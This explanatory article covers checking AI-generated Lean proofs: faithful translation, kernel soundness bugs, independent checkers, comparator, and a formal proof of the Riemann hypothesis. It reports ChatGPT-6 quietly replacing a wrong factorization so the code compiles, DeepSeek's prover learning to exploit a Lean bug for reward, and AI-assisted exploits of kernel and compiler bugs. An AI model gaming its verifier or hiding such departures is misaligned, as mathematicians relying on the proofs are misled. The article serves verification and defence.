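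ChatGPT-6 was asked to write in Lean a given proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. ChatGPT-6 instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither factor is negative for the allowed values of x, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the code compiled could easily have believed that the original argument was sound.

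The chatbot behaved this way because such systems revise their code until Lean accepts a proof of the given statement, and Lean doesn't check whether that proof still follows the prose argument. If the prose argument is wrong, the chatbot can succeed only by departing from it.

This limits an older use of formalization. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, suggests formalizing a proof one is unsure of to see whether it breaks, and gives the Liquid Tensor Experiment as an example. That works if the person or program doing the formalizing follows the argument and reports where it fails. A model that is only required to complete the formalization can work around a gap without the author learning about it.

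Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step solves an equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional torus, where F is given, φ is unknown and N takes the derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m in terms of those of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

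We can see where the two numbers come from by writing F as a sum of waves with frequencies k. If we control s derivatives of F, the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ˢ. Solving the equation costs one power of |k|, and taking m derivatives of φ costs another m:

```
paper:  s = m + 4   terms shrink like 1/|k|^3
Lean:   s = m + 5   terms shrink like 1/|k|^4
```

In two dimensions the sum over all frequencies is finite for any power above 2, so both versions work. The Lean bound is weaker because it assumes more about F. This doesn't affect the theorem, since the functions involved have derivatives of every order and Lean has checked that the rest of the formal proof works with the weaker bound. But that code doesn't prove the paper's bound, so a mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere has to check the paper's written proof.

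The other main example is a bound involving the pressure of the fluid. The paper relies on a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operators, possibly because it is simpler to formalize, and reaches a different bound. The two bounds are hard to compare because the Lean one includes a quantity that the paper's does not.

When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-6 to look for mismatches in these two places, it reported each in just over three minutes. They write that checking both the prose and the code by hand was very time-consuming. AI systems may be practical for finding differences like these, even if people still have to confirm them.

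These findings show that Lean did not certify OpenAI's prose, but they don't show that the prose is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about that, and write that the Lean code does tell us the theorem is correct. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also see little remaining doubt that the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, although they find most of the prose incomprehensible. They report that many of the prose and Lean versions in OpenAI's October release differ in subtle or significant ways.

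The same is true of human proofs. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true although its published proof was wrong. Axiom's repair does not make the original argument correct. Cureton and colleagues documented the problem and published a list of errata. If the agents had repaired the proof without telling anyone, readers might have taken the formalization as confirmation of the published proof.

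Asher compared parts of the Fermat formalization with the papers it follows. For each part, one AI agent listed the differences and a second looked for mistakes in the first agent's report. Asher found no mathematical error in the papers or the code, but several results differ in scope or form. For instance, a standard survey defines a modular elliptic curve by three equivalent geometric conditions. The Lean code instead requires a modular form whose coefficients match numbers obtained by counting points on the curve. Asher could not find a proof in the code that connects the two definitions. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't need that connection, but a reader would need it to get the survey's version of the modularity theorem.

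### How hard faithful translation is

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, faithfully translating mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in every case.

Their argument uses an imaginary textbook. Its author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which

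```
p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0
```

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x₉. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial, but the sentence makes sense only if N exists.

For some polynomials, there is no least n without a solution. In a simpler version with only x₁ and x₂, if p = x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n. If a translator uses Mathlib's function for the least element, Lean sets N to 0 and r to 1 and accepts a proof of the identity, even though the number in the original sentence doesn't exist.

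To find out whether N exists, one would have to find an n for which there is no solution. Checking even a single n can mean ruling out infinitely many candidates, which is as hard as the halting problem, and there are infinitely many values of n to check. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide the question for every polynomial, even if it has access to the answer to every halting problem. With more elaborate definitions, the problem can be arbitrarily high in the standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems. They conclude that no AI system can always either translate a text faithfully or correctly report that it has no faithful translation.

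The theorem has little bearing on most real papers. It covers every polynomial in an infinite list, including some that nobody would write down. A careful author proves that an object exists before using it, and the translator can formalize that proof too. The theorem applies only to a translator that must always decide, so if the paper contains no such proof, a translator can return "unknown" or state the result as "if N is the smallest such number, then the identity holds". The conditional version keeps the author's assumption visible without settling whether it is true.

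Theorem proving has comparable limits in the worst case, since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement about whole numbers is true, but AI systems have still proved many such statements. The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof arose because the acceptance test didn't require the code to follow the paper. The theorem doesn't explain them, since both estimates are well defined.

A project by Meta gives a better idea of the difficulty in practice. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were done, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved in the algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib.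 Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

These comments are about two of the 26 books, and models have improved since. Still, they support part of the case against automated proofs in DeMillo and Lipton (2026). *The Industrialization of Noise* makes three main objections, one of which is about specification.

### Ways to check a statement

The most reliable approach is to keep the statement short and use only definitions from Mathlib. The reader then has a few lines to check, and many people have used the definitions and would probably have noticed a mistake. Mathlib also includes statements, checked by its maintainers, of some famous conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis. This approach doesn't help with the Hodge conjecture or other problems whose basic objects are missing from the library. It also doesn't settle whether the official wording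 states the right question.

It also helps to put the statement in a separate challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A contributor to the Lean discussion board recommends importing nothing outside Mathlib in such files, so that everyone has a clear target. The tool Comparator, which the next section covers, can then confirm that the finished proof matches the challenge. This check catches a prover that changes the theorem or adds an axiom, but it can't catch a mistake in the challenge file. OpenAI's code for the Lech paper is in a folder of such challenges, and the challenge for that paper is to prove the corollary.

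For a theorem that isn't in Mathlib, the Lean community's guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the statement matches the claim. An expert can notice a missing condition or an odd definition that no program would flag. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that AI systems had formalized his own papers correctly. But he already knew the mathematics well. Checking the 5,600 lines behind the classification requires someone who knows both Lean and the exceptional groups, and has the patience to read them all. Links between the code and its source, like those in Axiom's Stacks Project library, can save time, though someone still has to compare the two.

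AI systems can do some of this reading. A common method is back-translation, in which a model turns the Lean statement into prose and a person or another model compares that prose with the original. It works best if the first model hasn't seen the original and so can't repeat it. Back-translation can reveal a missing condition or a changed inequality. It is less likely to catch a misleading name or a default value, because a model may describe what the name suggests without reading the definition.

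Bastounis and colleagues object that the back-translation may be unfaithful too. This is a serious problem for a long proof, but much less so for a five-line statement that a person can read alongside its translation. A program that scores how well two versions match is useful for deciding which statements people should read first, but Jiang and colleagues stress that a high score doesn't establish that the two versions mean the same thing.

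Proving simple lemmas about a new definition, as the system Theo does, can also expose mistakes. Suppose someone defines a prime as a natural number divisible only by 1 and itself. The lemmas "7 is prime" and "6 is not prime" both hold, but an attempt to prove that 1 is not prime would fail and reveal the mistake. A lemma exposes an error only if the faulty definition gives the wrong answer in the case it tests, so unusual cases, such as 0, 1 and the empty set, are often the most informative.

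You can test the finished theorem in a similar way, by using it to prove something that should follow from it. The version of Fermat's Last Theorem for exponents that are multiples of 4 fails this test because it doesn't cover cubes. The test is good for finding theorems that are too weak, but it misses any weakness that doesn't affect the chosen consequences.

### Whether the proof is evidence for the definitions

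Nobody is known to have checked the definitions in the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups. Buzzard writes that Axiom's proof is "by far the strongest evidence" that the statement says what was meant. The proof can count as evidence because the theorem is unusually sensitive to certain mistakes.

According to the classification, every finite simple group is on a list. Suppose a typo made the definition of the Monster, the largest exceptional group, describe some other group. The real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the formal statement would be false. Any mistake that removed another group would also make it false. Since Lean accepted a proof, we can be confident that no group is missing, as long as the kernel is sound and the definitions of "finite" and "simple" are right.

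The proof is much weaker evidence that the list has nothing extra. If a definition is too loose and admits an extra group, every finite simple group is still on the list. In the extreme case, one entry could be so loose that it covers all simple groups, which would make the theorem trivial. Axiom's proof makes that unlikely, since it follows the published argument through a hundred milestones instead of finding a shortcut. But a definition that admits only a few extra groups could easily go unnoticed.

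To rule out extra groups, one can prove that each group on the list is simple and has the expected number of elements. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) does this for eight infinite families and 15 of the 26 exceptional groups, but not yet for the Monster. Höhn built the groups from objects such as codes and lattices, so someone would also have to prove that they are the same as the groups in Tau Ceti before his results could support Axiom's statement.

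Buzzard's reasoning carries less weight for an open conjecture. Mathematicians already knew that the classification was true and roughly how its proof went, so they would expect the formalization to succeed if the statement was right. With an open conjecture, a system may succeed because the formal statement is accidentally weaker than the conjecture. It is therefore safer for people to check the statement before anyone has a proof, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

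## Whether the proof checker can be trusted

A correct formal statement doesn't help if Lean accepts an invalid proof of it. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar, co-author of a proof checker called Candle, published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a recent version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

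### What has to work

The kernel is a program, so its result depends on other software and on the machine that runs it. A compiler turns its source code into processor instructions, and a runtime manages its memory and does arithmetic on very large numbers. The kernel's rules must also be consistent, and the theorem it accepts must be the one people asked about.

| What has to work | What a fault could do | Main protection |
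|---|---|---|
| Lean's logic | Allow a contradiction to follow from the rules | A model of the rules in set theory |
| The kernel | Skip a check that the rules require | Independent checkers |
| Compiler and runtime | Run a correct kernel incorrectly | A checker built with other tools |
| Operating system and hardware | Corrupt the data or the result | Repeating the check on other machines |
| Comparison of statements | Let a proof of a different theorem through | Comparator |

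Faults outside the kernel are a practical concern. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that tests of a data-compression program verified in Lean exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program accesses memory beyond the space set aside for it. The bug was in Lean's runtime, which the program's correctness proof didn't cover.

Compiler faults can affect proofs more directly. The kernel normally carries out the calculations in a proof itself, but the tactic `native_decide` saves time by running compiled code and accepting the result as an axiom. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a text-handling function whose compiled version gave different answers from its definition on certain extreme inputs. Any statement can be proved from such a contradiction, and the company's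 researchers used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

The editor showed its usual double check mark, but `#print axioms` listed the three standard axioms and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name. Independent checkers can't check proofs that use `native_decide`, because they don't have access to Lean's compiler. Lean's developers fixed the memory fault about three hours after the report and the remaining disagreement within five days.

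### How comparator works

Checking a stranger's proof is also a security risk, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it. Mathematicians use this ability to create notation and tactics, but a malicious file could use it to change the meaning of a symbol or tamper with Lean itself. Buzzard writes on Xena that he compiled Anthropic's Fermat code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

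Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For honest work, it recommends a tool that replays the stored proofs through the kernel. This catches theorems that a tactic has added to Lean's records without a check. However, the tool assumes that the stored files are correctly formatted, and an attacker could forge them.

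In May 2025, Rute called for an official, secure tool that would trace a proof's axioms and compare its statement with a reference version. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, built a tool called comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions and now recommends it for any proof that may be malicious.

Suppose we want a proof that n³ − n is always divisible by 6. We write the theorem in a challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the prover supplies a solution file containing the same theorem and a real proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, it then works as follows:

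1. It builds each file in a sandbox that restricts where the code can write.
2. It exports the results as plain data, with definitions and proof terms but no code that could run.
3. It compares everything that the theorem's statement uses in the two files, including the definitions behind it.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms we have allowed, normally the standard three.
5. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel and, if we wish, through nanoda.

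The third step catches redefinitions. If the solution file had redefined the divisibility sign so that every number divides every other, its theorem would look exactly like ours, but comparator would reject it because the definitions differ.

Comparator's verdict still depends on several assumptions. The challenge file and everything it imports must be trustworthy, and the solution must not have been compiled on the same system beforehand, since its code could have altered the challenge. The sandbox must contain the code it runs, and at least one of the checkers must check the proof correctly.

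Some challenges also need a person to look at the answer. Suppose a challenge asks the solver to fill in a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to it. Comparator will accept a solution that puts the Riemann hypothesis itself in the blank and proves that it is equivalent to itself.

Comparator also cannot detect a mistake in the challenge. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with a deliberately faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The faulty version replaces the equation with a subtraction of natural numbers, for which Lean gives 0 when the result would be negative. The primes 3 and 3 then count as a solution for 20, because 6 − 20 is 0 in Lean. The online version of comparator ran six kernel checks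 on a proof of this version, and all six correctly accepted it, because the faulty statement is true.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

Kumar produced his disproof with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a proposition that should have no proof, and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

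The fault involved nested inductive types, such as a tree in which every branch holds a list of smaller trees. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel failed to check one part of some of these definitions, so it could accept an invalid definition that led to a contradiction. Lean's logic requires this check, so the mistake was in the program and not in the logic.

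Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, did check the part that the kernel skipped. But the version that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, and the invalid proof relied on both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a developer at the Lean FRO, suggested that the two bugs were found around the same time because AI models had become strong enough to find them.

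Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the kernel bug, because Lean's front end, which processes source code, performs the check that the kernel omitted. Only code that passes a definition directly to the kernel could trigger it, so some users proposed restricting such code. De Moura called the idea misguided, since an attacker could also bypass the front end by writing the stored files directly. In his view, the kernel has to reject invalid definitions whatever the rest of Lean does.

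Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more bugs, using an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. It found further programming mistakes in the kernel, which the developers fixed. Again, only code that bypassed the front end could reach them, and nanoda caught them all. On August 24, de Moura published a second postmortem, which covered the wider bug hunt. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants, after many years with very few.

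### How much a second checker adds

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher lesson from the Collatz episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares keeping proof terms for a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either.

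De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, described such cases, since nanoda caught every bug OpenAI's system had found. These bugs came from a deliberate search, not from a theorem anyone had claimed, but they show that a second checker can catch errors the kernel misses.

How much it helps depends on whether the checkers fail for the same reasons. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 invalid proofs. Suppose also that a fault common to both lets through another 1 in 10,000. The chance that every checker accepts an invalid proof is then:

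```
two checkers, no shared fault      1/1,000 × 1/1,000       = 1 in 1,000,000
two checkers, shared fault         1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000  ≈ 1 in 9,900
third checker with the same fault                          ≈ 1 in 10,000
third checker without that fault                           ≈ 1 in 9,900,000
```

The shared fault makes the pair about a hundred times less reliable than the simple multiplication suggests. Adding a third checker reduces the risk a thousandfold if it doesn't have the same fault, but almost not at all if it does. For example, Mario Carneiro's independent checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because he had ported that part of its code. It would not have rejected the Collatz proof, but an up-to-date nanoda would have.

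These calculations assume that errors occur by chance. But a person or an AI system searching for a proof that every checker will accept is looking for the rare cases in which they all fail. The Collatz proof combined two unrelated faults, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

Paulson would rather have a smaller kernel. In systems such as HOL Light, users build inductive types outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles such types itself, which makes it more complicated. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness, and calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, "the ultimate". Lean's developers have since begun to simplify the kernel's rules and have also tried to prove that a checker for Lean works correctly.

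### Con-leche and its consistency proof

On July 30, Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step in set theory as it ran. The extra bookkeeping made the modified checker too slow, and he abandoned it after a few weeks. His next checker, con-leche, relies on a single proof that covers every run of the program. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

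The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each Lean type T corresponds to a set [T], and each object of that type corresponds to an element of the set:

```
in Lean:        e : T
in set theory:  [e] ∈ [T]
```

The proposition `False` corresponds to the empty set, and a proof of `False` would have to correspond to an element of that set. The empty set has no elements, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`, provided the set theory is consistent.

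The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The guarantee also requires that the theorem about con-leche means what people think it means, that the official kernel correctly accepted its proof, and that Lean's compiler and runtime execute con-leche correctly.

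The official kernel, a separate program written in C++, checked the proof. Relying on con-leche or Claude to confirm it would have been circular. The kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote a proof, so Claude's authorship is no reason to trust this one, or to doubt it once it has passed.

The official kernel could still have an undiscovered bug that this proof exploits, but con-leche would accept something false only if it also had a mistake of its own. Running other checkers on the proof can reduce the risk further, and is much less work than finding every bug in the official kernel. This doesn't answer DeMillo and Lipton's broader objection, discussed in a later section, that every checker needs another to check it.

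A consistency proof for con-leche can't rule out a faulty compiler. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime, so a bug in Lean's compiler that affected con-leche would be very unlikely to affect con-ron in the same way.

By October, users could run all these checkers with one command. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. Adding `--paranoid` also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. The extra checks take little time. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and needs about 30% fewer processor instructions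 than the official kernel.

Lean users relied on con-leche the following month to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean4lean may become the third verified checker. Carneiro has worked for years on a proof that it follows Lean's type theory, and de Moura expected the proof to be finished within months. Because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, this work also tests the kernel's design. Carneiro would have found the Collatz bug when he tried to verify that part.

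De Moura writes that the present method of exporting and rechecking a project doesn't scale to very large projects. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, but one recent project has more than 50 million, and Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura's team wants more compact export files, and checkers that can process a project in stages.

### Formal proofs and human referees

Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 person-years of work. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales says he values the consistency of mathematics and "its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

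His case for Lean starts with its logic. In 1901, Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves. If this set is an element of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Set theory avoids the paradox by restricting which sets exist. In type theory, on which Lean is based, the set's definition is a syntax error.

Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to express standard set theory in Lean's kind of type theory, and a version of that type theory in set theory with added axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version of type theory would therefore produce one in the extended set theory. This gives mathematicians who trust the extended set theory a good reason to trust the logic, though the kernel could still have bugs.

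No reliable error rate exists for either Lean or human referees, but they miss different kinds of errors. Referees overlook mistakes in ordinary reasoning, such as the false claim from 1986 that Axiom had to work around in the classification of finite simple groups. De Moura's slides, *Lean*, give a smaller example from a paper by Tao. One step required n − 3 to be positive, but Tao had assumed only n > 2, which allows n = 3. Lean rejected the step, and Tao added a footnote to the published paper. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew in October over a sign error had no Lean code.

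The kernel bugs found in the summer of 2026 could hardly have caused mistakes like these, because proofs written in the ordinary way could not trigger them. A bug in a checker is also much easier to recover from. Once the developers fix it, they can recheck every stored proof, whereas journals can't referee a century of papers again. So for a proof written in good faith, Lean is far better than a referee at finding gaps, if the formal statement is right.

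Human referees are better than a proof checker at catching a proof that is meant to deceive. According to a comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a 2026 post about a bet on Lean's security, anyone who looked closely at Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture could see that it was cheating. A human reader would expect such a disproof to contain some mathematics about the conjecture, but no kernel checks for that. Buzzard therefore rejects both the view that Lean code settles whether a proof is correct and the view that the soundness bug made Lean's checks nearly worthless. He wants people to test AI-generated code before they rely on it.

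### Whether AI systems exploit bugs unasked

On December 3, 2026, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He considers the apparent exceptions publicity stunts. The Collatz disproof may be one such stunt. Breitner says in the same comment that Kumar found the bug and used it to publicize his company, which works with Candle.

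The best evidence against Breitner's view is that DeepSeek's small prover model learned to exploit the `apply?` bug without being asked to. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward".

The DeepSeek case doesn't directly contradict him. The bug was in Lean's front end, and the kernel never accepted the invalid theorems. The model also wrote each proof in one go, so it was not an agent searching Lean for weaknesses. It probably produced such scripts by chance at first, then more often as training rewarded them. But someone who relies on the proof is misled either way, and the same process could in principle reward a model for exploiting a kernel bug.

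Other evidence is weaker. One of the two people betting on Lean's security, who gives his name as Max, says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the kernel bugs deliberately or found some because a model cheated in training. De Moura's account of a specialized cybersecurity system points to a deliberate search. In December 2025, Rute said AI systems had so far rarely exploited quirks of Lean. Breitner can speak only about what he has seen, and AI companies train many of their models in private.

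Max has bet $256 that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated proof that passes comparator despite a subtle flaw in its statement or an exploit of Lean, and that experienced Lean users will need at least 48 hours to find the problem. His opponent, Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more soundness bugs and AI systems that exploit them. But he is betting that Lean users will notice quickly, because they can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways. The invalid definition in the Collatz proof, for instance, fails as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. He worries more about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof, now that language models can write 100 million lines.

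## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. Lean users took about a day to confirm that it is correct, but mathematicians are still working out why it works.

### The hypothesis and its formal statement

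The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of about 78,630 primes below a million. The true count is 78,498, about 130 fewer. If the hypothesis holds, the error in estimating the number of primes below x is less than √x · ln x / (8π) for any x above 2,657. When x is a million, this bound is about 550. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that this is essentially the best possible bound on the error.

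Riemann connected the primes to the zeta function. When s is a complex number with real part above 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and there is exactly one smooth way to extend this function to every other complex number except 1. Each zero, a number s where ζ(s) = 0, adds a wave to the count of primes up to x. The wave's swings grow like √x if the zero has real part 1/2, and would grow like x⁰·⁶ if it had real part 0.6. The "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on hardly affect the count. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2.

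Mathlib contained a formal statement of this at least two years before anyone had a proof. In slightly different notation, it is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

Its parts mean the following:

- `∀ s : ℂ`: take any complex number s.
- `riemannZeta s = 0`: suppose that s is a zero of the zeta function.
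- `¬∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)`: suppose that s is not a trivial zero. Since k can be 0, the formula gives −2, −4, −6 and so on.
- `s ≠ 1`: suppose that s is not 1.
- `s.re = 1 / 2`: then the real part of s is 1/2.

Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, which would turn 1/2 into 0, but here it compares 1/2 with a real number, so it uses ordinary division. The zeta function is undefined at 1, where Mathlib gives it a default value of about −0.98. Since that isn't 0, the condition `s ≠ 1` excludes no zeros, but it saves readers from having to look up the value.

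The statement also depends on what `riemannZeta` means. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the zeta function as the only holomorphic function (roughly, one with a derivative at every point) that is defined everywhere except at 1 and equals the sum where the real part of s is above 1. Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` has these properties, so it must be the right function, however the library constructs it. Loeffler and Stoll also used this part of the library to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7.

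### What Alpöge released

Alpöge posted the code with a four-page note. The code proves five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are variants of the zeta function. They are used to study the distribution of primes that leave a particular remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as primes ending in 7, just as the zeta function is for all primes.

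According to Anthropic, Claude had tried to resolve the hypothesis in August 2026 and failed, but the attempt produced a related result. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied that result, and Claude formalized it in Lean with another employee, Eric Easley.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the announcement, in which Alpöge credits himself with the direction and Claude with much of the execution. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem, and he found a setting in which the real problem resembled the toy version. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline, which Claude compiled, starts on October 6 with a related argument from OpenAI's release and ends on November 16. Quanta Magazine concludes that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems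 to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model, a judgement that relies mostly on Alpöge's own account.

He released only Lean because he had nothing readable to offer, and he admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics. The note gave the length of a prose version as more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote on X three days later that the length was a joke, and that he had made the text as long as he could because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages, still four times the length of the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

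### A day of checking

Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, compiled the code on the day of its release and published a record of his checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists these results as of 22:05 UTC that evening:

| Check | Result | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules (files) | No errors | Finished at 16:43 UTC |
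| List the axioms used by the five theorems | Passed | Only the standard three |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | Accepted | Finished at about 18:17 UTC |
| Nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| Con-leche, newest version, on the exported proof | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Con-leche, comparison of statements | All five match | Finished at 21:19 UTC |
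| Lean4lean on the compiled files | Accepted | Five modules needed a higher step limit |
| Con-leche and con-ron as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined | One type not supported |
| Lean4lean as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Not applicable | Could not read the older files |
| Lean's kernel on the exported proof | Still running | Uses a single thread |
| Comparator from start to finish | Still running | Statements and axioms had passed |

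The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes of plain data, with about 1.5 million definitions and theorems. No checker rejected it. The two checkers that declined it did not support one kind of type in the proof, in which an object can contain a function that returns more objects of the same type. Breitner had just created con-leche, and his newest version could already handle this type. Lean4lean had trouble with five modules because long calculations exceeded its default limit.

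Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files he used with the official copies. They matched byte for byte, so nobody had altered the definitions the statement relies on.

The list of axioms mattered because Alpöge's code uses Lean 4.33.1, which, like every earlier stable version, contains the bug that Trail of Bits used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in September. That exploit leaves a fourth axiom in the list, and the Riemann proof has only the standard three.

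### The four grounds for certification

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof on November 21. It used four criteria that Kevin Buzzard had published on his blog eight days before the announcement:

1. The statement is right. It is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
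2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it, and they got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Lean users put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and both comparator and con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the exported data, which malicious code in the source files could not have reached.

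The Riemann proof is much easier to certify in this way than the classification of finite simple groups, although its code was also far too long to read. Its statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, so nobody had to trust thousands of new lines to know what the theorem means.

The certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, but Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked all five theorems on the university's servers. He started from Alpöge's archive, searched the source for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, and ran the compiler, the kernel and nanoda. The checks finished on November 21 without errors. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes these checks and explains why the formal statements express the ordinary and generalized hypotheses.

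Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with the help of Claude Code, so a version of Claude helped operate the programs that checked Claude's proof. Others don't have to take their reports on trust, because they published logs and instructions, and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can download Sutherland's files and run con-leche on them in a few minutes. As Williams (2026) puts it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all of the checkers had unnoticed bugs.

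### What people know of the argument

Alpöge says his argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. Mathematicians proved that version long ago. Proving it reduces to counting the solutions of an equation.

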